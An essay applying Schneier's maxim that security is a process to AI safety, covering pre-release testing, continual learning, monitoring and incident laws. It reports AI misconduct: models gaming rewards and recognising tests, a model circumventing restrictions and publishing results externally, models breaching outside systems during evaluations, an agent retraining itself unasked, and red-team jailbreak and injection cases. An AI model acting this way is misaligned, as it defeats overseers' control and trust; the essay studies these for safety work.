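# "Security is a process, not a product": Schneier's maxim applied to AI safety

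## What Schneier meant by a process

"Security is a process, not a product" is a maxim of the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who made it a theme of his 2000 book *Secrets and Lies*. The product is something an organisation buys or certifies once and then relies on, such as a firewall, which controls what traffic may enter its network. The process is the continuing work, by people as well as machines, of preventing attacks, detecting those that get through and responding to them. Schneier reasoned that products always have flaws, so an organisation that relies on them alone has no plan for when one fails.

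Researchers and companies now make a similar claim about artificial intelligence. Developers run pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model's abilities and behaviour before it is put to use, whether inside the company or by the public. The claim is that no such test can settle whether a model is safe, and that the work has to continue for as long as the model is in use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes making a safety case, the structured argument by which a developer justifies a release, as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification". Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) rejects as unrealistic the idea that technical advances alone could guarantee AI safety, and the title of Casper's *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* states a similar view. These papers make the case in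 their own terms. Schneier came close to joining them when, in *On AI Security* (2026), he recommended BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), a report from a machine-learning security institute.

### From mathematics to process

Schneier began *Secrets and Lies* as a correction to *Applied Cryptography*, which he had written some seven years earlier. In the preface, he admits that the earlier book described a mathematical utopia, with algorithms that would keep secrets safe for millennia. In the earlier book's second edition, he wrote that "we need to protect ourselves with mathematics". Readers concluded that cryptography was a magic dust they could sprinkle over their software. A colleague told him that the world was full of bad security systems designed by people who had read his book.

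Schneier went on to work as a consultant, designing and analysing security systems, and found that their weak points were in the hardware, the software, the networks and the people rather than in the mathematics. The problem might be bad programming, a poor operating system or a carelessly chosen password. In the afterword to *Secrets and Lies*, he recalls that attackers kept breaking his firm's designs once customers started using them, including carefully tested implementations.

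Schneier had written two-thirds of the book without giving the reader any hope, and he put the manuscript away for more than a year. In *A Personal Message from the Author*, he says he found a way forward in April 1999, when he decided that security was about managing risk, and that detection and response mattered as much as prevention. Until then he had thought as cryptographers do, naming the threats, choosing a countermeasure for each, and counting any threat that got through as defeat. That approach suits a cipher, since nobody can make a message secret again once an enemy has read it. Reviewing the book in *Tangled in the Threads*, Udell (2000) contrasted a cracked message, where the loss is final, with a business, which has to keep operating after an attack.

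Before the book, Schneier (1999) used the maxim as a headline, "Security Is Not a Product; It's a Process", in the December issue of his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*. He discussed a flaw in a Microsoft component that someone had found in April 1999. Microsoft issued a patch, a change to software already in use that removes a known flaw. Over the Halloween weekend, hackers still defaced more than 25 websites, apparently because the administrators had never installed the patch. Schneier recommended a modest process of following the sellers' updates for every piece of software you run, learning to read your systems' logs, and doing so daily.

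### The argument of April 2000

A fuller version came four months later, when Schneier (2000), in *The Process of Security*, widened his magazine column from cryptography to security at large. He reused the essay in *Crypto-Gram* that May, with small changes, under the title *Computer Security: Will We Ever Learn?*, and the table of contents of *Secrets and Lies* lists a section called "Will We Ever Learn?" in the chapter on the future of products. The essay is a polemic, and he does not number his steps, but they come to this:

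1. Security flaws are inevitable.
2. Beta testing, in which customers try a product before its general release, does not reveal them.
3. Sellers bear no liability for them, so the market gives sellers little reason to remove them.
4. Risk is a matter of degree, and a business needs manageable losses rather than perfect security.
5. Therefore businesses need processes of detection and response alongside prevention.

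Schneier uses the history of buffer overflows to argue that flaws are inevitable. A buffer overflow happens when a program accepts more data than it has made room for. The surplus spills into other memory and can give an attacker control. Specialists knew of the problem in the 1960s, and the Morris worm exploited it publicly and on a large scale in 1988. In 1998, more than two-thirds of the advisories from CERT, which publishes warnings about vulnerabilities, still concerned buffer overflows.

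A record like that shows that flaws persist, but not that they are inevitable. Schneier gives two explanations for their persistence. One is the market. He wrote in the 1999 newsletter that buggy software is inevitable "as long as market forces reward it", which makes the inevitability conditional. The other is that modern systems have so many components and connections, some unknown even to their designers, that insecurities always remain. New laws could change the market but would do much less about complexity, so complexity is the safer basis for claiming that flaws are inevitable. The claim then applies to whole systems but not to every part of them. Schneier himself, in 2001, called strong encryption the one security problem that the field had solved.

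He has since applied the premise to AI. In August 2025, Schneier wrote, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, that no AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions) was secure against prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the model reads. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) gives a more general reason for doubt: language models work statistically, so they cannot supply the hard assurances that safety engineers require at each stage of building a system.

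One of Schneier's own cases illustrates the premise about beta testing. He had come across a file-encryption product that accidentally saved the key in readable form. A tester who encrypted a file and reopened it would have noticed nothing wrong, because everything worked. *Product Testing and Verification*, a chapter of *Secrets and Lies*, adds that flaws can occur anywhere from a product's original design to its users' procedures, and that a single flaw can break the security of the whole system.

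Taken literally, though, Schneier's claim that "no amount of beta testing will uncover security flaws" is too strong. People do find flaws, as the advisories show, and Schneier says in the same chapter that the best test of a cryptographic method is years of public attempts to break it. Ross Anderson writes in the textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* that assurance comes down to whether capable, motivated people have attacked the system. Schneier's argument needs only the weaker premise that expert attack finds some flaws and that failing to find more does not prove none are left.

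Schneier uses liability to explain why so many flaws reach customers. A carmaker whose cars explode on impact will lose in court, but in 2000 the buyer of a useless firewall had no claim against anyone. Buyers also could not tell good security from bad, so sellers gained nothing by spending extra time and money on it. He cites studies in which 90 to 95 percent of bugs were harmless, which made it cheaper to ship the product and fix whatever customers complained about. These were the legal and market conditions of the time, and he expected both to change. Schneier (2001) predicted that insurers would start charging companies according to the products they used, and that sellers of shoddy software would lose business as a result.

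*Security Mindset* draws lessons for AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) from one practitioner's experience in software security. It reports that the most reliable predictor of an organisation's defect rate was how far its leaders supported security work. This is only one person's experience, but it fits Schneier's account of how incentives made software so bad. But it also implies that better incentives would improve software and so reduce the need for detection and response.

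### Losses a business can bear

Schneier despaired for a while because flaws will always remain. The idea that risk comes in degrees helped him out of it. He argues that you either avoid a threat or you don't, whereas a business can decide how much risk to accept. His example is the credit card industry, which lost $10 billion a year to fraud in the United States alone, yet neither Visa nor MasterCard showed any sign of going out of business. The companies could estimate that they lost about five times as much on telephone transactions as on transactions with the card present, and about ten times as much on internet transactions, so they knew where to spend money on better security.

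The card fraud example works because each theft is small compared with the industry's income, thefts are common enough to estimate, the losses are financial and can be repaid, and the industry survives to learn from them. Schneier's 2001 essay on insurance relies on the same assumption when he says that the owner of a properly insured warehouse doesn't really care whether it burns down. But he did not limit the maxim to such losses. In the chapter of *Secrets and Lies* on security processes, his list of what will happen despite every precaution includes hacked networks and lost money, and ends with people dying. The examples of shops and card companies don't show that a society can absorb every loss. Schneier took up this difficulty in 2018, when he contrasted the software industry's habit of releasing products and fixing them later with the older practice of getting dangerous products right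 first.

### The intruder in the logs

In the anniversary foreword to *Secrets and Lies*, Schneier (2015) calls the chapter that joins protection, detection and response the most important part of the book. He concedes that the combination may look obvious, but in 2000 the field still equated security with protection. The April essay follows an attacker through a company's network to show what detection and response add.

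The attacker first exploits a flaw in the firewall to get inside. He then evades the intrusion detection system, which watches for signs of attack, so two products the company bought have failed. But to do serious harm he wants root access, or full control, on one of the company's internal servers, and his attempts to get it appear in that server's audit log, a routine record of events on the machine. If someone at the company has the job of reading those logs, they catch him while the intrusion is still in progress. Otherwise, the log still records the break-in but is useful only afterwards.

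In this example, the company survives two failures because a person was watching a third place. The point of the process is to make that possible. The example differs from the chain to which Schneier often compares security, which is only as strong as its weakest link.

The conclusion depends on more than the inevitability of flaws, however. The intruder has to leave traces in a record he cannot erase first, someone who can recognize an attack has to read that record in time, and the response has to come before the damage is done. Schneier recommends practices that make these conditions more likely to hold, such as regular audits of those doing the monitoring, but he does not state the conditions as premises. The Register's *Security patch approach is failing*, written in 2001 after the Code Red worm had spread through Microsoft web servers, questioned the last condition on the grounds that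 monitoring is reactive and attackers may do serious damage before anyone responds. It still described monitoring as a worthwhile addition to patches.

A similar idea in AI safety comes from a different source. Boaz Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) credits the computer scientist Butler Lampson with the remark that the alarm, not the lock, keeps burglars out of your house. Barak concludes that detection matters more than prevention for truly dangerous uses of AI, whereas Schneier claimed only that it matters as much.

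### Products, patches and Counterpane

Schneier thought products were necessary, though the maxim is often misread as saying they don't matter. In the April essay he says that processes do not replace products and are "a way of using security products effectively". Eight of the essay's twelve closing practices come under prevention, including limiting each user's privileges and designing systems to fail safely, as a cash machine does when it shuts down instead of paying out. *Secrets and Lies* puts the maxim at the head of its part on technologies. In *The Future of Incident Response*, Schneier (2014) explained that he had meant the maxim strategically, against the belief that anyone could ever be done with security. Tactically, he wrote, security is both a product and a process. Protection relies mostly on technology, detection relies on people, process and technology in roughly equal parts,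 and response relies mostly on people.

The other misreading is that "process" means installing patches. This is partly understandable, since keeping up with updates came first on Schneier's list in the 1999 newsletter. But by March 2001 he had lost patience with what he called the patch treadmill. In one average week, an alert service had listed 19 new patches and ten new vulnerabilities for which no defence existed. Administrators lacked the staff to keep up, could not take critical systems offline, or found that a patch broke something else. Patching also couldn't fix flaws that nobody had found. He still wanted patches installed, but he now looked to monitoring to keep systems secure when patches were missing.

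Schneier also sold monitoring. In the summer of 1999, within months of his change of mind, he and the executive Tom Rowley started Counterpane Internet Security, a company that watched its customers' networks for attacks. BT bought it in 2006, as RCPmag's *BT Buys Security Specialist Counterpane* reported. The chapter on processes in *Secrets and Lies* closes with a section on outsourcing them. Readers wrote in to accuse him of advertising, and he replied in the same March 2001 newsletter that he had built the company because years of watching products fail had already convinced him of the value of monitoring. The dates are consistent with this, though we have only his word for the crucial one, his change of mind in April 1999. His opinion matched his business interest again in 2014, when he wrote that the decade belonged to incident response while he was chief technology officer of a start-up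 in that business, as *Bruce Schneier Departs BT For Startup Co3 Systems* records.

This doesn't weaken the evidence on buffer overflows or uninstalled patches, which anyone could check. Schneier's claim that a company which monitors its network carefully enough will "catch a hacker regardless of what vulnerability he exploited" deserves more suspicion, because it is the closest to the sales pitch. He supported it with a comparison to burglar alarms and gave no figures.

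## What a test before release shows, and how long it stays true

A good test result is an AI developer's nearest equivalent to Schneier's firewall. It can mislead because the testers missed something or because the system has changed since the test. Schneier was writing about the first problem in April 2000. Software changed then too, but people had to write and install each change. An AI system can change through use, so the age of a test result matters as well as its quality.

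### No meter for security

In *No Security Meter for AI*, the report that Schneier recommended without adding an argument of his own, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) argues that a company cannot secure its AI by getting the highest possible score on a security benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Publishing a benchmark often contaminates it, because the questions can end up in the data that developers train on. Systems can also cheat. The institute cites UC Berkeley research in which a system got near-perfect scores on eight of the most prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing a single task. Many security benchmarks also measure the wrong thing, as Gary McGraw, the institute's co-founder, told Fortune (2026) in April. A model may be very good at security work, such as finding flaws in code, and still be easy to attack.

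BIML compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when specialists concentrated on buffer overflows and on attacking finished programs from outside. Over the next decades they began reading the code, then analysing the design, and eventually using standards such as the Building Security In Maturity Model to assess how a company works rather than any one program. BIML expects AI security to develop the same way. This view is close to Schneier's maxim, but a company can follow every recommended practice and still ship something insecure. BIML accepts this, and says that even good processes will not provide a way to measure how secure a system is.

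The claim that benchmarks "don't actually work for measuring AI capabilities" is too strong, as was Schneier's claim about beta testing. The Berkeley result shows only that a high score can be worthless, and a failed test is still good evidence of a flaw.

### Safety outside the model

BIML treats security as a property of a whole system, which nobody can measure by testing one component. Two years earlier, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a parallel argument about safety in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, where a criminal emails someone a link to a malicious web page. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the web page, which the model writing the email has no access to, so a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping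 it from writing emails at all. They make much the same argument about biological weapons, because most of the questions a terrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general.

A red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses, learns little by asking whether a model can be misused, because the answer is always yes. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that red teams instead give early warning of new capabilities attackers gain, so that people can strengthen defences outside the model, such as email scanners.

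The original essay limits its argument mainly to misuse and allows exceptions such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make in any context. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to the blanket claim and holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others around it. Given the exceptions, the two positions are similar. But the original essay covers less of the problem now than it did in 2024, because models increasingly act on their own. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) described how OpenAI's models had autonomously breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. No user had hidden a bad purpose from the models. Their own tendencies mattered, as did the environment in which the testers were running them.

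Between 2021 and October 2024, Microsoft's red team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, including both bare models and complete applications. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes a model that usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the testers laid the same instructions over an image. In another operation, the team used a request in a little-used language to discover an application's internal functions, then extracted private data by planting instructions that made the model write a script to run those functions. Testing the model alone would have missed this weakness, because it lay in how the application's parts worked together.

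The paper's last lesson is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. One reason is that, in theory, if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Training can therefore make an attack harder but not impossible, so the practical aim is to make attacks require more resources than they are worth. The team does this through repeated rounds of attack and repair. The team adds that even a model that perfectly obeyed an agreed set of rules would need more work, because people will change the rules.

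The theoretical result shows only that such a prompt exists, not that anyone can find it with reasonable effort. So "never complete" doesn't mean hopeless, and the paper predicts that prompt injection, like the buffer overflow, will persist but be largely under control. The paper doesn't estimate how many flaws the operations it describes missed, and it is hard to see how it could.

### OpenAI's update of April 2025

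These limits apply even to a model that never changes. But after a test, the developer may replace the model with a new version. Its instructions, tools or stored memory may also change, and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, may change through use.

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. It finished the release the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had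 given too much weight to short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Willison (2025), writing under the same title, compared that account to a good postmortem after an outage.

Before release, the new version scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, although OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems. Some expert testers did say that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released the new version.

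OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model handled memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The trial with users was unlikely to reveal this, because it also relied on thumbs-up ratings and stated preferences, and a model that had learned to please people would do well on both.

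OpenAI tested the version it released, but not for sycophancy, so the failure came from a gap in the tests rather than an outdated result. The good record of earlier versions no longer applied to the new one. The company now tests for sycophancy and says it will let behaviour problems block a release, even on the basis of testers' impressions. It also concedes that real-world use will keep revealing problems its evaluations miss, so its users still do some of the testing. OpenAI fixed the problem quickly because it runs the model on its own computers and had kept the old version.

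### What surrounds the model

A model's behavior can change a lot while its weights stay the same. OpenAI's Sunday-night fix reduced the problem by rewriting some instructions. Anyone who can edit a system prompt can make a well-tested model behave worse. A deployer who connects the model to patient records or a payment system also creates risks that the original testers never saw.

Memory makes this a gradual change. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, models a system's response as a random draw from a distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*), where *x* is the user's input and *z* is everything the system carries with it, including earlier messages, stored notes and weights. If the system is frozen, *z* never changes, and the same question always has the same distribution of answers. Once the system keeps notes, that distribution can be different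 next month or in another person's copy. Even within one long conversation, current models sometimes become less capable or less reliable at refusing harmful requests.

Testers could give the model an artificial memory before release, but a realistic one would be hard to make. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, points out that months of real work leave a chain of causes and effects in a memory, and that invented notes would lack this chain, even in large numbers. But people can read notes written in ordinary language and delete any that turn out to be harmful, which they can't easily do with changes to weights.

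### CodeBot

Fazl Barez's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published, uses a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, to show what happens when a model's weights change after release. CodeBot passes its evaluation before release because it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. Over the next six months, its weights change whenever a user accepts a suggestion, rejects one or corrects a mistake.

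1. CodeBot's abilities drift. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for good reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. The test of its abilities now describes an earlier model.
2. Its refusals erode. Some users respond to a refusal by saying that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the training rewards satisfied users, CodeBot learns that people who push back are usually legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less.
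3. It comes to recognise tests. Evaluators tend to write formal, systematic questions, and CodeBot learns to be more careful when it sees them. A new test then measures how it behaves in tests.

CodeBot's refusals weaken without anyone attacking it, because the same weights hold its safety training and its coding skills, and nothing protects one from changes to the other. Neural networks are known to lose old abilities as they learn new ones, and the lost abilities can include refusing.

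CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the evidence for its three steps is uneven. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite experiments in which developers retrained models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour and the models then misbehaved in unrelated areas. This makes unplanned drift plausible, although those were deliberate, one-off rounds of training. A model can recognise tests without learning in use. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, research lead at the coding company Cursor, says its model can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and behaves differently there. That happened in training, so a frozen model can already have the problem when it reaches evaluators.

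Barez writes of evaluators that "they evaluated a product, but users consume a process." He does not cite Schneier, and by "process" he means the change in the thing being defended, whereas Schneier means the work that defenders do.

### Models that already learn from use

Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. A month later, Barez thought the leading models were still fairly far from doing this. Specialised coding models had already come much closer.

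Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains it on users' reactions. In a simplified version, the model receives a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so the model learns to make suggestions only when that chance is above 25%. The company took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

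By March 2026 Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, a larger model that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. The company collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

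Composer is the closest real system to CodeBot, but its weights stay fixed between releases, and each new version has to pass tests before anyone uses it. Its releases therefore count here as very frequent developer updates, which Cursor bases on what users do. Cursor describes tests for loss of performance but mentions none for refusals.

Composer also learned behaviors that Cursor didn't want. Cursor had been discarding any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Later the model learned to avoid penalties for risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question instead. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

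Models that change their own weights are at the research stage. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, summarises a November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, who gave a model a damaged version of itself and had it repair the error. Larger models did better. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent with a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model it was running on, although nobody had asked it to. The experiments also showed that this kind of training can remove a model's refusals.

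### Keeping a test up to date

Barez suggests four remedies and says that none is fully developed. Drift bounds would keep a model within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and trigger a new test if it went further. Somebody would have to choose the measure, and a small change in the weights can produce a large change in behaviour. Update logs would record what the model had learned from, which would help investigators after a failure but wouldn't prevent one. Developers could also separate the stable parts of a model, which hold its safety behaviour, from the parts that learn. This would address the cause of CodeBot's eroding refusals, but it would require models built differently from today's. The last remedy is continuous certification, in which regulators would monitor a model's behaviour as it changes instead of approving the model once.

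Barez argues that testing a model continuously, instead of only before release, would make the tests part of what it learns from, and it might learn to pass them rather than to be safe. Evaluators can partly address this by switching off learning during a test, or by testing a copy and then deleting it, so the model never learns from the questions directly. But developers will still change the training when they see bad results, and over many rounds this too can favour models that are good at passing tests.

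He puts more hope in looking inside the model. If researchers could identify the internal mechanisms that produce refusals, they could check after each update that these still worked. This might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods mostly describe a model that isn't changing, and researchers don't yet have mature ways to follow a mechanism through millions of updates.

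Pacchiardi, Barez and colleagues propose testing a system's trajectory, meaning how it changes as it learns, as well as its state on one day. Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long series of simulated users, tasks and attacks. At intervals they would pause the learning and test each copy, to map how the system can develop. They would use the same records to train a monitor that forecasts how a copy in real use will change, early enough for someone to intervene.

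The paper gives two reasons why simulated copies of a learning system may not forecast its behaviour. Learning may be chaotic, like the weather, so that two almost identical copies soon behave quite differently. It may also have several stable end points, and every simulated copy could settle into a harmless one while some rare sequence of events leads to another. One bad run would prove that the danger exists, but no number of good runs can rule it out. Any search for flaws has this limit, but here there are far more possibilities to check. The paper suggests designing systems that can be forecast, for instance by limiting how much a system may learn before someone checks it, and by pausing or reversing the learning when the forecasts become unreliable.

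### Patches and learned changes

Ordinary software also changes after its tests, and Schneier complained in 2001 that patches sometimes broke things. But an engineer can usually read a patch, test it and remove it without touching the rest of the program. When a model changes by learning, its developer can list which weights changed and by how much, and still not know what the model learned. Nobody can yet reliably remove one bad thing a model has learned and leave the rest. The developer can go back to an earlier version, but loses everything useful the model has learned since.

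Learning in use therefore strengthens Schneier's case against relying on a product. His argument depended on testers missing flaws, whereas CodeBot could have passed a perfect test and still become dangerous. But learning in use also weakens the process he recommended. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers set up their monitors using the model they released, so a monitor may raise false alarms about things the model has since learned to do properly, and miss new kinds of failure. When something goes wrong, investigators have to work out whether the original training, the later learning or both caused it. Wilf-Townsend adds that users would gain control over how a model develops while most of the expertise stayed with the developer. If an insurance agent's daily work slowly taught a model to discriminate, the agent might be the person least able to notice.

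This is less serious if someone can test and reject a change before it reaches users. Cursor can, because it holds one central version and decides when to replace it. If each customer had a copy that learned separately, every copy would need its own tests, and there would be no single version to return to. Even Cursor has little time for testing, because its five-hour cycle also has to include collecting the data and retraining the model. Some of the people who test the leading models told Axios that their time had shrunk from weeks to days.

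## Monitoring, incident response and legal duties

When testers have only days before a release, more depends on what the developer does afterwards. For an AI model, detection and response in Schneier's sense consist of six steps: noticing a failure, containing it by pausing or withdrawing the model, finding the cause, repairing it, writing a test that would have caught the failure, and reporting what happened. The steps form a loop because the next version has to pass the new test. OpenAI went through these steps when it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

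A simple formula, which is this reference's own illustration and comes from no source, shows how much the speed of the loop matters:

expected harm per month = failures per month × harm per day × (days to detect + days to repair)

Suppose a system fails twice a month, each failure does 10 units of harm a day, and the company takes 20 days to notice a failure and 10 to repair it. The expected harm is 2 × 10 × 30, or 600 units a month. Halving the number of failures through better testing would reduce that to 300, while cutting the total time to notice and repair each failure to 3 days would reduce it to 60.

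That comparison makes response look better than it should, because it compares a halving with a tenfold cut. Halving the delay would also give 300, and the formula doesn't show which improvement is cheaper. With these numbers, even instant repair would leave 400 units, because most of the delay comes before anyone notices the failure. The formula also works only if harm builds up evenly and stops with the repair, so it doesn't fit a failure that does all its damage in the first hour, or harm that no response can undo.

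### Barak's case for detection

Much AI safety work tries to prevent harm by training models to refuse harmful requests. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Boaz Barak ranks detection above prevention for several reasons. One is that someone serious about building a weapon won't give up after a refusal. They will combine public information, human help and whatever partial answers they can get, so somebody has to find them and stop them.

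Refusal is also difficult because, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted, a company often can't tell the purpose of a request from the request itself. In Barak's example, 90% of the people who ask a biology question have good reasons and 10% have bad ones. Flagging the question for an investigator doesn't make the answer worse for honest users, so a company can reasonably flag many more questions than it refuses. Finally, an attacker has to get past a refusal only once, but has to avoid detection with every question.

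That last advantage depends on how good the monitor is. If one user in 10,000 means harm and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others, investigators get about 100 false alarms for every real one. Barak accepts that investigation takes resources, and that monitoring may need more computing power than answering users' questions. He also sees a drawback for privacy, since the same monitoring would make it easier for governments to watch their populations.

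Companies already do some of this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and cyberattacks. In each case, the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and it shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where it thought appropriate.

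In the comments under Barak's essay, one reader agreed with his conclusion but objected to his argument. Barak had argued almost entirely from cases of customers making harmful requests, which the reader considered a tiny fraction of the risk from powerful AI. The reader thought detection mattered because catching an AI scheming against its developers would be evidence that might change what people and organisations do. Barak replied that he likes to use examples that already exist, and that the point holds beyond misuse. He thought some detection would always be necessary, particularly if a small fraction of AIs turned out to be misaligned, but he wasn't relying on it to change policy.

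### OpenAI's long-running model

Eighteen months later OpenAI had an incident that involved the behavior of its own model rather than a malicious customer. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone on hard problems for very long periods. A limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring when it began to behave in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had not covered. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. It once published results outside the company despite instructions to share them only internally. OpenAI quickly withdrew them, but other researchers had already seen the method and were using it.

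OpenAI paused access and looked for causes. The model retained its instructions less reliably late in a long session. The company's controls also checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved.

In response, OpenAI trained the model to retain its instructions and built a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. After a pause, the user reviews what happened and decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI also turned the failures into new evaluations and found that models that improved on these behaved more safely in real use.

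With the new safeguards in place, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious circumvention.

This is Schneier's process working much as he described it, but the evidence is OpenAI's own account. OpenAI doesn't say what share of the unwanted actions the safeguards caught, and it graded the ones they missed itself. One of those was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage because it timed out, but a stricter judge might have graded it by what it would have done if it had finished.

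The repair also covered only one model. A day later, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, in which several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Barak's critic had expected detection to have this kind of effect.

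### Failures before release

Anthropic reported three incidents of its own on 30 July, after reviewing transcripts of old tests, and later found a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during the kind of cybersecurity evaluations the company runs before a release. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

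Several steps of the loop went badly. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Staff found the missing transcripts while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their developers. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

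The company's first account of the cause was also wrong. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed the internet was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It couldn't find a single root cause in their training. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe, so it added tests modelled on the incidents. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

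Anthropic also checked whether its current monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught them reliably. Another new set, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the worst incident because the model had concluded that nothing was real and the monitor accepted that conclusion. The monitor was relying partly on the model's own account, whereas the intruder in Schneier's example left traces in a log that the server kept.

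All this happened before the models were available to the public, or in tests unrelated to public use. Korzekwa warned in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023) that rules borrowed from product safety assume harm comes after release, whereas the public risk from advanced AI begins during development. A better-sealed test environment would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but it isn't a complete solution. In a further case, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

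The danger extends beyond tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents used inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. Monitoring therefore has to start when a company first lets a model act, which may be months before a customer sees it.

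### What the laws require

Legislators have made parts of the loop compulsory. The American laws apply to large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The EU AI Act imposes separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring.

| Law | Who has the duty | Main duties after a test | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Monitor the system throughout its life; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Originally August 2026; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring |
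| EU AI Act | Deployers of high-risk systems | Put competent people in charge of oversight; monitor the system; keep its logs | As above |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |
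| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Undergo an independent audit every year | In force from the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

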